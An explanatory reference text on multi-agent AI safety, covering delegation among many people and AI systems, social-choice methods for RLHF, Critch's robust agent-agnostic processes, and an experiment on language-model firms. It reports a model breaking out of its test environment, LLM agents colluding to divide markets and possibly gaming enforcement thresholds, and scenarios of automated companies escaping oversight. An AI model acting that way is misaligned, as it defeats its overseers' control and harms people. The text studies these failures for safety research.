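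Delegation by many people to many systems does not necessarily lead to disaster, and Critch and Krueger describe two opposing views. On the optimistic view, people with good tools for single/single delegation (one person, one system) will coordinate by ordinary political means, so nobody has to solve multi/multi delegation (many people, many systems) in advance. Such coordination has precedents. Countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and engineers agreed on the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

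The pessimistic view is that technology can move faster than people can manage it. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, interactions between competing firms' trading algorithms set off a sudden, severe fall in the market. Critch and Krueger also ask what would happen if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution or power struggles could also accelerate too quickly for anyone to respond.

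Speed probably explains much of the difference between these examples. Negotiators had years to deal with the ozone layer, but the flash crash happened too quickly for any negotiation. Ordinary politics therefore looks more promising for harms that develop slowly and visibly, as long as the people who profit from them are willing to stop.

Critch and Krueger argue that, as a precaution, it is wise to work out the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before society becomes unstable enough to need the answers, though they don't predict which view will turn out to be right. They also point out that progress can help research while making deployment more dangerous. A breakthrough in single/single delegation gives researchers a better basis for studying groups, but if companies immediately use it to release many capable systems, those systems will start interacting before anyone understands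 the consequences.

### When no developer is responsible

Critch and Krueger classify the ways people could deploy a misaligned prepotent system by what its developers knew and intended. A single team might not recognise that its system is prepotent, or that it is misaligned. The team might also know the danger and either lose control of the release or release the system deliberately. In the remaining category, *uncoordinated development*, no single team is responsible.

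For example, Group A deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning projects. The system isn't prepotent, because it lacks one important cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. A safety review of either product alone might have found nothing wrong. To foresee the danger, somebody would have had to assess what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination.

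Four social conditions make such outcomes more likely:

- **Development races:** Competing teams take resources away from safety to get ahead of each other.
- **Economic displacement:** Automated companies replace human ones until people have no bargaining power.
- **Enfeeblement:** People lose mental or physical abilities because machines do so much for them, and then mismanage dangerous technologies.
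- **Impaired discussion:** False alarms, party politics, secrecy or associations with science fiction stop people from discussing the risk sensibly.

Economic displacement could lead directly to uncoordinated development. If automated companies took over mining and forestry as well as finance and manufacturing, they might be able to supply one another and grow without people. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, even though nobody had decided to build or deploy it.

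Races might be easier to prevent by technical means. Critch and Krueger propose systems that several institutions can control together, for example by requiring a password from each of them before the system runs. A laboratory with a guaranteed say in a shared system has less reason to rush out its own. They caution that such arrangements could conflict with antitrust law, and that partners who shut the system down too often would make it useless. They have no technical proposal for repairing public discussion, and suggest social science instead.

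### Which research would help?

ARCHES doesn't rank its research directions. Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch gave each of ten established fields scores out of ten, which he described as entirely subjective. "Helpfulness" is how much he thought further contributions to a field would reduce existential risk, considering everyone who might use the results. "Neglect" is how far technical progress in 2020 fell short of what he thought necessary.

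| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 |
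| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended harm during a task | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems that interact | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 |

Preference learning and robustness come last because Critch expected companies to pay for them anyway. Advertisers want to know what people like, and a company can't sell a product that keeps breaking down. He thought more research would therefore mostly lead companies to release products sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties. He applied the same reasoning to alignment research in general and thought its main value for existential safety was educational.

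The fields with high scores help people govern AI. Critch argued that governments rarely require something that looks technically impossible, and that a company can dismiss a demand more easily when the necessary method is ten years away than when it is one year away. Researchers who develop the method early can therefore make a future demand reasonable. Interpretability is a single/single field, but it scores well partly because rival institutions may find it easier to reach agreements if they can understand each other's systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scores badly even though it studies groups, because Critch expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might also learn to cooperate in ways that exclude people.

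Critch's discussion of agent foundations shows how much harder safety becomes at the scale of a society. Suppose people delegate to AI systems a million times, and each delegation is safe with probability *p*. If the delegations are independent, all of them are safe with probability *p*^1,000,000. For that probability to reach even 55 percent, *p* has to be about 0.9999994. Real failures may not be independent, since copies of one model can share a flaw. Critch thought agent foundations taught researchers more about existential risk than any of the other fields, but he gave it only 3 for helpfulness because people could also use its results to build harmful systems.

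### Objections to the ratings

Rohin Shah's objection in the comments on Critch's post seems to me the most serious. Suppose a government demands that chatbots never deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers would have to train a chatbot to comply and then ensure that it still does in unfamiliar situations. The first task is very close to preference learning and the second is robustness, so the two fields at the bottom of the table may be necessary to meet the demands Critch most wanted met.

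Paul Christiano questioned the claim that better robustness only speeds up releases. He suggested that a company might release a product once its combined reliability and speed are good enough, so a discovery that improves reliability would lead to slower but safer products. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than anything else that companies effectively wait for a fixed level of it, and the discovery would just let them reach that level sooner. The Uber case fits Christiano's model better, since the engineers there gave up a safety feature for a smoother ride. Christiano also asked why existing institutions couldn't manage the remaining problems with the help of aligned AI, and the two debated this at greater length.

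A commenter called Nisan doubted that the market would supply good enough alignment. A product can pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits while still having a flaw that becomes catastrophic in a more powerful system. Later events have supported this worry, since OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make its models follow instructions and one of them still broke out of its test environment. Daniel Filan, another commenter, thought alignment was necessary for existential safety, because people will want powerful systems and those systems have to behave as planned, but he did not think it was sufficient.

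The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed that aligning each system with its user might not be enough, but she wasn't convinced that society-wide alignment should be the main focus. She thought the priority depended on whether alignment with individual users would be solved in time anyway, how hard each problem is, and whether one has to be solved first. It also depended on how bad the world would be if AI served only a small elite.

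The governance argument also drew doubts. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already require such companies to document their development process and submit to audits, and can keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on AI developers without any new technology. Filan added that demands for accountability can be unjust or ineffective, for example when established firms influence regulations to keep competitors out. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

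Nisan also argued that we may first have to solve the simpler problem of making an AI system do what one person wants. We may need that solution before we can build, for example, a system that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third.

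## What should one system do when several people share it?

Two companies that buy an AI system together have to settle what it does when they disagree. Critch and Krueger call this multi/single delegation, a category that also includes a chatbot serving millions of people. Two owners can each say how much they value every outcome, but the chatbot's developers know little more than which of two answers a user preferred, so they need a method closer to voting.

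### Fixed weights

For a small group of owners, the classic answer is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It concerns *Pareto-optimal* policies, which nobody can improve for one owner without making them worse for another. If the owners agree on how likely each outcome is, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of their utilities,

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

and the weights stay the same for as long as the system runs.

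Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain geometrically where the weights come from. Each policy is a point on a graph, with one owner's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The system can choose between two policies at random, and varying the odds gives every point on the line between them, so the set of points has no dents. Each point on the set's upper right edge is therefore the furthest the set reaches in some direction, and that direction gives the weights.

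The owners still have to choose a point on the Pareto frontier, so they have to bargain over the weights. They also need a common scale, because doubling every number in one owner's utility function has the same effect as doubling that owner's weight.

### Owners who disagree about the facts

Fixed weights stop working when the owners hold different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

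If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90% confident that the cake is the colour that gives it to them, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this policy before seeing the cake. No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy. With equal weights, halving scores 20 and giving the cake to one person scores 15, whatever the colour. If Alice had enough extra weight for the robot to give her the whole red cake, it would give her the whole green cake too.

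The better policy is really a bet, and the same reasoning applies to serious decisions. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist own a system that runs a factory, and each starts with a weight of 0.5. The optimist gives a rise in demand a probability of 0.8, and the pessimist gives it 0.2. Before the system starts, it needs a plan that maximises

0.5 × (optimist's expected utility) + 0.5 × (pessimist's expected utility).

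Each expectation has one part for a rise in demand and another for a fall. The parts for a rise are

0.5 × 0.8 × (optimist's utility) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (pessimist's utility).

What the system plans to do after a rise affects only these parts, so the best plan for that case weights the owners 0.4 to 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. In general, each owner's weight is the starting weight multiplied by the probability that the owner gave to what the system has since observed. If both owners make the same forecast every year, the weights move like this:

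| What happens | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Demand rises | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Demand rises twice | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Demand rises, then falls | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The arithmetic matches Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, but the weights measure each person's influence. The system still judges how well a plan serves the pessimist by the pessimist's own beliefs, not the optimist's, but it gives the result less weight.

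### Would the loser keep the deal?

Critch and Russell think that making these bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided that the owners still uphold the contract once they know who has won. That would be hard for the loser. If a red cake arrives, Bob gets nothing, though he could get 20 by breaking the deal and taking half, and he agreed to the deal because of a forecast that turned out wrong. A court might hold a company to such a contract, but not a powerful state. The passwords that Critch and Krueger suggested for jointly controlled systems would even make it easier for the loser to break the deal, since an owner with a veto can stop the system from running.

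A smaller bet would give the loser less reason to break the deal. Suppose the robot gives the winner the whole cake with probability one half, and otherwise cuts it in half. Alice and Bob then each expect 23.5 at the start, which is less than the 27 they expect from the full bet but more than the 20 they get from an even split. Whoever turns out to be wrong about the colour still expects 10, instead of the 0 they would get under the full bet.

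The theorem also assumes that the owners do nothing after the system starts, and Critch and Russell leave the more realistic case to future work. An optimist who would gain control of a factory if demand rose might place a few large orders to push demand up. The owners must also know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from their disagreement. In practice, a confident partner may know something the pessimist doesn't, so the pessimist should perhaps move towards the optimist's forecast before signing, which would leave them less to bet on.

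### Voting on what a model should do

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the raters disagree, this procedure already combines their preferences, in a way that is hard to see. The paper argues that developers should choose the method openly, using *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of collective decisions. In one version of the proposal, a jury ranks the possible answers and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before developers train the reward model.

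The field's most famous result sounds discouraging. Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.

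Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all four are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson to be that developers must relax the last condition. Many reasonable rules then become available, and the trouble is that they disagree. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
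| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. *Instant runoff* removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B 12 to 11. *Ranked pairs* compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. Collecting more rankings in the same proportions would not settle which option the group wants.

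*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which deals with combining benchmark results, drops the first condition of Arrow's theorem and allows only rankings with a certain structure. For instance, if answers run from cautious to bold and every rater likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite, majority votes don't form cycles. The theorem also covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to Harsanyi's weighted sum, which uses information about how much people care. Developers usually lack that information.

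Raters may also lie. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 brings it down to 4, closer to what the rater wants. If developers use the median instead, the result is 6 either way, so the rater gains nothing by lying.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the same protection in RLHF. They proved that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. But with *k* raters, a method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, because it must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Their compromise takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each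 feature of an answer, and the gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more data. This requires the system to combine features freely, for example by making an answer more detailed without making it longer, which is often impossible with real answers.

### How current training treats disagreement

Ordinary RLHF resembles Borda count, one of the voting rules above. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two rank answers identically when comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. RLHF therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate.

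It also inherits a weakness of the Borda count. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Then a third answer is added, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than the original. The 60 rank A first, B second and the paraphrase third, while the other 40 rank B first, the paraphrase second and A third. With two points for first place and one for second, A scores 120 and B scores 140, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce paraphrases all the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

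Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because the same parameters score them all. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second, because that ranking lets it fit the other comparisons better. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

A larger problem is that comparisons reveal little about how strongly people feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. At β = 10, someone who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 73 percent of the time.

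If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, so at β = 10 even the best method might deliver only a fifth of the achievable average. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit.

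*Nash learning from human feedback* does as well as any method can on this measure. It trains a model whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any rival model. For the 23 people above, out of every eleven answers the model would give A three times, B seven times and C once. Varying the answer this way seems sensible for a chatbot that answers a disputed question thousands of times, but it is harder to accept from a system that must decide once whether to build a dam.

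Asking people better questions may help more than finding a better formula for combining their answers. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to pursue any chosen balance between total benefit and equality.

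### Principles from a fair process

Somebody still has to choose that balance. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and needn't identify the true ones. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) goes further and proposes aligning AI with whatever principles a fair process produces. Gabriel and Keeling find two common standards incomplete when an action affects several parties: following the user's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both neglect the need to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects.

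*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested one such process on 2,508 people in five studies. Behind a *veil of ignorance*, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, people choose principles before they know their own position. Participants behind the veil more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. Considerations of fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk.

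This result conflicts with the cake bet, which always leaves one owner with nothing. A system that put the worst-off owner first would cut the cake in half instead. Owners who each want to get as much as possible by their own forecasts may therefore need a different system from owners who want a fair rule.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining "fair". That is true, but the move may still be worth making, because people who will never agree on a policy often accept an election. Legitimacy is a harder requirement. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to provide it where people reasonably disagree about morality.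 A company that surveys the public but decides for itself how to use the answers gives the public no authority over the decision.

### Does sharing prevent a race?

Critch and Russell hoped that countries with an acceptable share in a joint system would have less reason to race each other. For example, suppose a powerful system is worth 100, each side loses 10 by racing, and there is a 20 percent chance that the race ends in an accident that leaves nothing for anyone. A country with an even chance of winning if there is no accident values racing at 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 30. An equal share of a joint system is worth 50, so the country does better by sharing.

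Now suppose that each country is 90 percent confident of winning. Each values racing at 62, and no division of 100 gives both of them that much. In principle, they could still agree to share by betting on who would have won. If some test could show this, and the winner received the whole benefit of the joint system, each would expect 90. But the loser would then have nothing to gain from the joint project and a strong reason to start a rival one, so the terms that make sharing most attractive at the start can cause a race later.

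More parties make agreement harder still. Conitzer and colleagues note that a group that feels badly served by a shared system may pool its resources and build another. Suppose three laboratories share a system worth 100, and any two of them could leave and build one worth 80. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair must receive at least 80, which makes 240 across the three pairs. But each laboratory belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 200. However the laboratories divide the benefits, some pair would gain by leaving. If two laboratories could build only a system worth 60, no pair would gain by leaving an equal split.

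Sharing is therefore most likely to prevent a race when few groups can compete, none is confident of winning, and each would lose a lot by leaving. The groups must also trust that nobody is secretly building a rival or will seize the joint system, and a better rule for combining their preferences does not create that trust. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for separate systems where cultures differ, just as friends might split up to eat at two restaurants. But they warn that separate AI systems, unlike the diners, may have to deal with each other afterwards and could come into conflict.

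## How can a harmful process continue whoever carries out its steps?

Groups that build separate AI systems instead of sharing one will compete, and competition can lead them all to a result that none of them chose. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that correcting or shutting down one participant may do little to stop such a process. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps.

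His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because different people can take the lead and choose the route without changing where the group is going.

A process can have either property without the other. In a relay team of four equally fast runners, anyone can run any leg, but one dropped baton loses the race. A company with a determined founder may recover from strikes and lost customers, but change direction completely when someone else takes over.

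Critch suspects that, for some dangerous AI processes, changing the structure of society could be easier than dealing with AI systems or companies one at a time. Similarly, it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group to skip a restaurant than to persuade one person to stay away while everyone else goes.

### Four routes to the same ending

Critch's main example is the *Production Web*, a network of automated companies that eventually runs without people. In the first version, competing software firms sell an assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't automate fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another. One of them then builds an assistant that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within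 a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers at most of these companies.

For a while people do very well. Workers leave with generous payments, and goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the companies are harming consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the factories and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

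Critch then retells the story with different participants and a different order of events:

| Version | What software takes over first | What happens to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work, then engineers' | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail |
| Engineering first | Engineers' work, then managers' | Companies escape oversight in the same way |
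| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Some banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and strict countries relax their rules or fall behind |
| Automated organisations | Deal-making | The organisations win people over with free houses and favourable news before governments can act together |

The last version is much faster than the others. A company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to set up organisations that make deals by themselves. By day 150 these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second year they build factories that each take about six hours to assemble and produce five more factories a day.

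All four versions end in extinction because Critch wrote them that way, so they illustrate the concept but don't show that the real economy behaves like this. Nearly every version assumes that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, which a commenter on the essay questioned. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to automation.

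### Flash wars

Critch's other kind of example is a *flash war*. Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, the systems automatically retaliate with full force. In the other, people watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate with full force. In both versions, a system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the resulting war kills everyone.

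Both versions rely on deterring major threats with major threats. Critch accepts that the war is also an accident, because more reliable detection would make it less likely. But a false alarm is so deadly only because both countries have promised an all-out response.

The flash war fits the concept less well than the Production Web does, because it can matter a great deal whether a person or a program takes the last step. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The standoff may be robust, since a country that disarms alone has reason to feel exposed and rearm. But the war itself depends on one malfunction, so repairing one sensor in time would prevent it.

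### What keeps the process on course?

Critch reasons that a robust process probably contains a *control loop*, a mechanism that keeps it on course. For example, a thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold, whoever opened the window. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Fast methods spread and slow ones disappear, so a company that brings back human approval loses business until it drops the approval or closes.

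Nobody has to intend the final result, and Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with aims. The idea of the loop is useful for forecasting because someone who has identified the pressure can predict that management and engineering will both become automated, even if they don't know which will come first.

### A market of ten firms

Critch describes RAAPs in words. The more exact definition below is this reference's own and is only a candidate. Let *X* be the outcome of interest once the process has run its course, and let ε be a difference too small to matter. The process is a RAAP if it meets two conditions:

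- **Agent-agnosticism:** Reassigning the roles among the agents changes *X* by at most ε.
- **Robustness:** If something disturbs any one agent and the process then continues, *X* ends up within ε of what it would have been.

For example, ten firms in an invented market compete for the same contracts, and people at each firm check every contract before signing it. The checks take one day at the fastest firm, two at the next, and so on up to ten at the slowest. At the end of each quarter, the slowest firm closes and an exact copy of the fastest replaces it.

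| Quarters completed | Average days of human checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.0 |

After nine quarters, every firm checks for one day, although no firm changed its policy. The market is agent-agnostic because it reaches this outcome no matter which company starts with which policy.

The process also continues if one firm reforms. Suppose a firm goes back to ten days of checks after the ninth quarter. The average rises to 1.9 days, but that firm is now the slowest, so it closes at the end of the quarter and the average returns to 1.0.

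Reforming the fastest firm at the beginning does slightly better. If it switches from one day of checks to ten before anyone has copied it, new firms copy the two-day firm instead and the market settles at two days. The market therefore meets the definition if we count a one-day difference as small. But if each new firm trims a tenth off the checks of the firm it copies, the early reform only delays the decline by about seven quarters.

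Suppose the firms stay the same but the replacement rule changes. Each quarter, a regulator closes the firm with the shortest checks if they take less than five days, and new firms may copy only a firm that checks for at least five. The firms that check for one, two, three and four days close first, and copies of the five-day firm replace them. After that, the slowest firm closes each quarter as before, and after nine quarters every firm checks for five days. The firms still compete on speed, but none can gain by dropping below five days.

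The regulator's timing also matters, because once every firm checks for only one day, there is no five-day firm left to copy. Someone must then reform one firm before the new rule can spread its policy to the other nine. The kind of reform that failed under the old rule succeeds under the new one, which supports Critch's view that changing agents and changing the rules between them are complementary.

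### Finding and weakening the loop

Critch wants competitive pressure reduced to a "tolerable level", but says that researchers still need to work out what that level is in each industry. One possible definition is that pressure is tolerable if a firm can do the checks people need and still survive. In the example of the ten firms, suppose customers will wait up to four days longer than the fastest firm takes, so a firm closes only if it is slower than that. If the fastest firm takes one day, the firms that check for six days or more close, but a reformed firm can keep five days of checks indefinitely.

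Detecting a loop in a real economy is harder because nobody publishes the replacement rule. Researchers could look for companies or countries that gave up a common practice and later returned to it, and for practices that survived a complete change of management. But people also return to a practice because it is a good idea, so researchers would need evidence that those involved disliked it and returned only because they were falling behind competitors.

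Once somebody has found a loop, they need to know which change would break it and who could make that change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how the conditions of a deployment lead to failures and then to harm. It distinguishes controls that an organisation can apply to its own agents from controls that need coordinated action. In the invented market, any firm can lengthen its own checks, but the only lasting intervention is to change the replacement rule, which no firm can do. A list of good practices for individual firms would therefore omit it.

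### Is this a new idea?

Critch credits several earlier ideas, including one from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. His answer is "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, which he uses to mean competition in which people sacrifice something they value to get ahead, until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead.

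Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* popularised the idea of *tightly coupled* systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Critch thinks that building such a system is itself a RAAP, because engineers often have to fix problems caused by one tight connection by adding another. He also borrows the sociological concept of a *field*, a social arena whose structure explains people's behaviour better than free choice or chance does. In his terms, mechanisms cause fields, which cause RAAPs.

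Some RAAPs could be good for people. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets*, in which private regulators would compete to find better ways of controlling AI. Critch endorses the proposal as an attempt to create a process that protects society. Competition would keep improving regulation no matter which regulator had the best idea.

RAAP has so many precursors that it may look like a new name for a *collective action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Critch's essay gives no way to tell in advance which processes will be robust, and after the event it is easy to find some "pressure" behind almost anything. Competition also doesn't always lower standards. Critch cites policy research on historical races to the top and to the middle, so we can't predict which way an industry will go from competitive pressure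 alone.

The label does identify something that the usual account of collective action can miss. In the earlier game, each of the two companies chose to skip testing because it benefited from doing so, whereas the ten firms make no choice at all. Even if every manager in the market were devoted to careful checks, closures and copying would still remove the checks.

This difference also matters for a well-known reply to Alexander, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, which argues that the trap weakens if people are even slightly unselfish, say 95 percent selfish rather than 100. In the ten-firm market, that helps if the unselfish people are customers who will accept a longer wait, but not if they are the managers of a firm that is about to close. AI systems that served those managers well might still negotiate a way out for all the firms.

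### Changing the rules for AI agents

If the definition is right, swapping the agents should change the outcome very little, and researchers can test whether it does. An experiment on *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues' approach, comes close to testing this and also shows what happens when the rules change. The approach relies on penalties that exceed what an agent gains by breaking a rule, like the fine in the earlier testing game. Pierucci and colleagues make agent-agnosticism a design principle, meaning that the same rules should work for simple programs and for language models.

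In the experiment, Pierucci and colleagues had language models run two firms that sell the same two products. Each round, a firm decides how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. The firms can earn more by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and has little competition. Earlier research had found that language models learn to do this without being told to collude.

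They compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- **No rules:** The models simply try to make a profit.
- **Written ban:** The models' instructions forbid collusion, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores them.
- **Enforced rules:** A program watches for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product. It first warns offenders, then fines them 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspends them. Firms can regain good standing by competing again.

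The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models the researchers tried.

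Three of these combinations used the same model for both firms and three used different models, but mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched ones. The averages for the six combinations ranged from 2.80 to 3.60 without rules and from 1.53 to 2.07 with enforcement, so the most collusive combination under enforcement colluded less than the least collusive one without rules. This is good evidence for agent-agnosticism, though only among three fairly similar language models. The experiment didn't test robustness, which would have required disturbing one firm partway through and seeing whether the market returned to its earlier state.

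Enforcement also has to catch offenders often enough. Pierucci and colleagues express this as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* is the expected cost of the sanctions, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the sanctions must cost the firm at least 200. The threat of sanctions was rarely enough by itself, since firms received at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The program issued 427 fines in total.

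Collusion may have fallen less than the scores indicate. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, and the researchers calculated the scores from the same two measures. A firm could therefore have improved its score by avoiding specialisation and concentration while still holding back output in some other way. The firms' combined profit fell from about 79,800 without rules to 66,800 with enforcement. This could reflect more competition, but part of the drop came from the fines. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they want to test markets with more firms and open communication.

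The enforcer in this experiment was a program outside the market, and neither firm could lobby it or move to a market without one. In the version of the Production Web where banks adapt, companies can move to countries with looser rules, and strict countries lose business. Governments are then in much the same position as the ten firms, and a country that is alone in enforcing strict rules may not be able to keep them.

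## If every AI system served its own user, what could still go wrong?

The managers in the ten-firm market would have lost their checks even if they had been devoted to them. Critch thought something similar could happen to people whose AI systems served them well. Very good single/single alignment (one system doing what one person or institution wants) would then not be enough to prevent the Production Web, his story of automated companies that end up running the economy without people. Several alignment researchers disagreed in the comments on his 2021 essay. They thought the companies in the story hurt their own shareholders so badly that the companies' AI systems can't have been aligned in the first place.

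### Which decision goes wrong?

Christiano asked Critch when and why the automated chief executive in Critch's story does something its shareholders wouldn't want. The system serves them at the start, but by the end they are running out of food and oxygen, so Christiano argued that it must act against their wishes at some point.

Christiano could think of two ways things could still go wrong. Aligned chief executives might hand over to unaligned successors, but that is an ordinary alignment failure. Or they might still want to help people but find that any company that does so falls behind. Christiano couldn't see how this second failure would happen in practice, because a company can compete for resources as hard as anyone and still let its shareholders decide how to use them. Competition explains why every company builds factories, but not why the factories stop serving their owners. If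 oxygen ran short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure it as it does to secure electricity.

Critch told a story in which a company's board meets regularly with its AI system to correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even if the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch called the system highly, though not perfectly, aligned because the board itself orders each reduction in oversight. He attributed the failure to the bargaining between boards.

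Christiano didn't accept the label. He considered a system clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want, or if it behaves well only when somebody can check.

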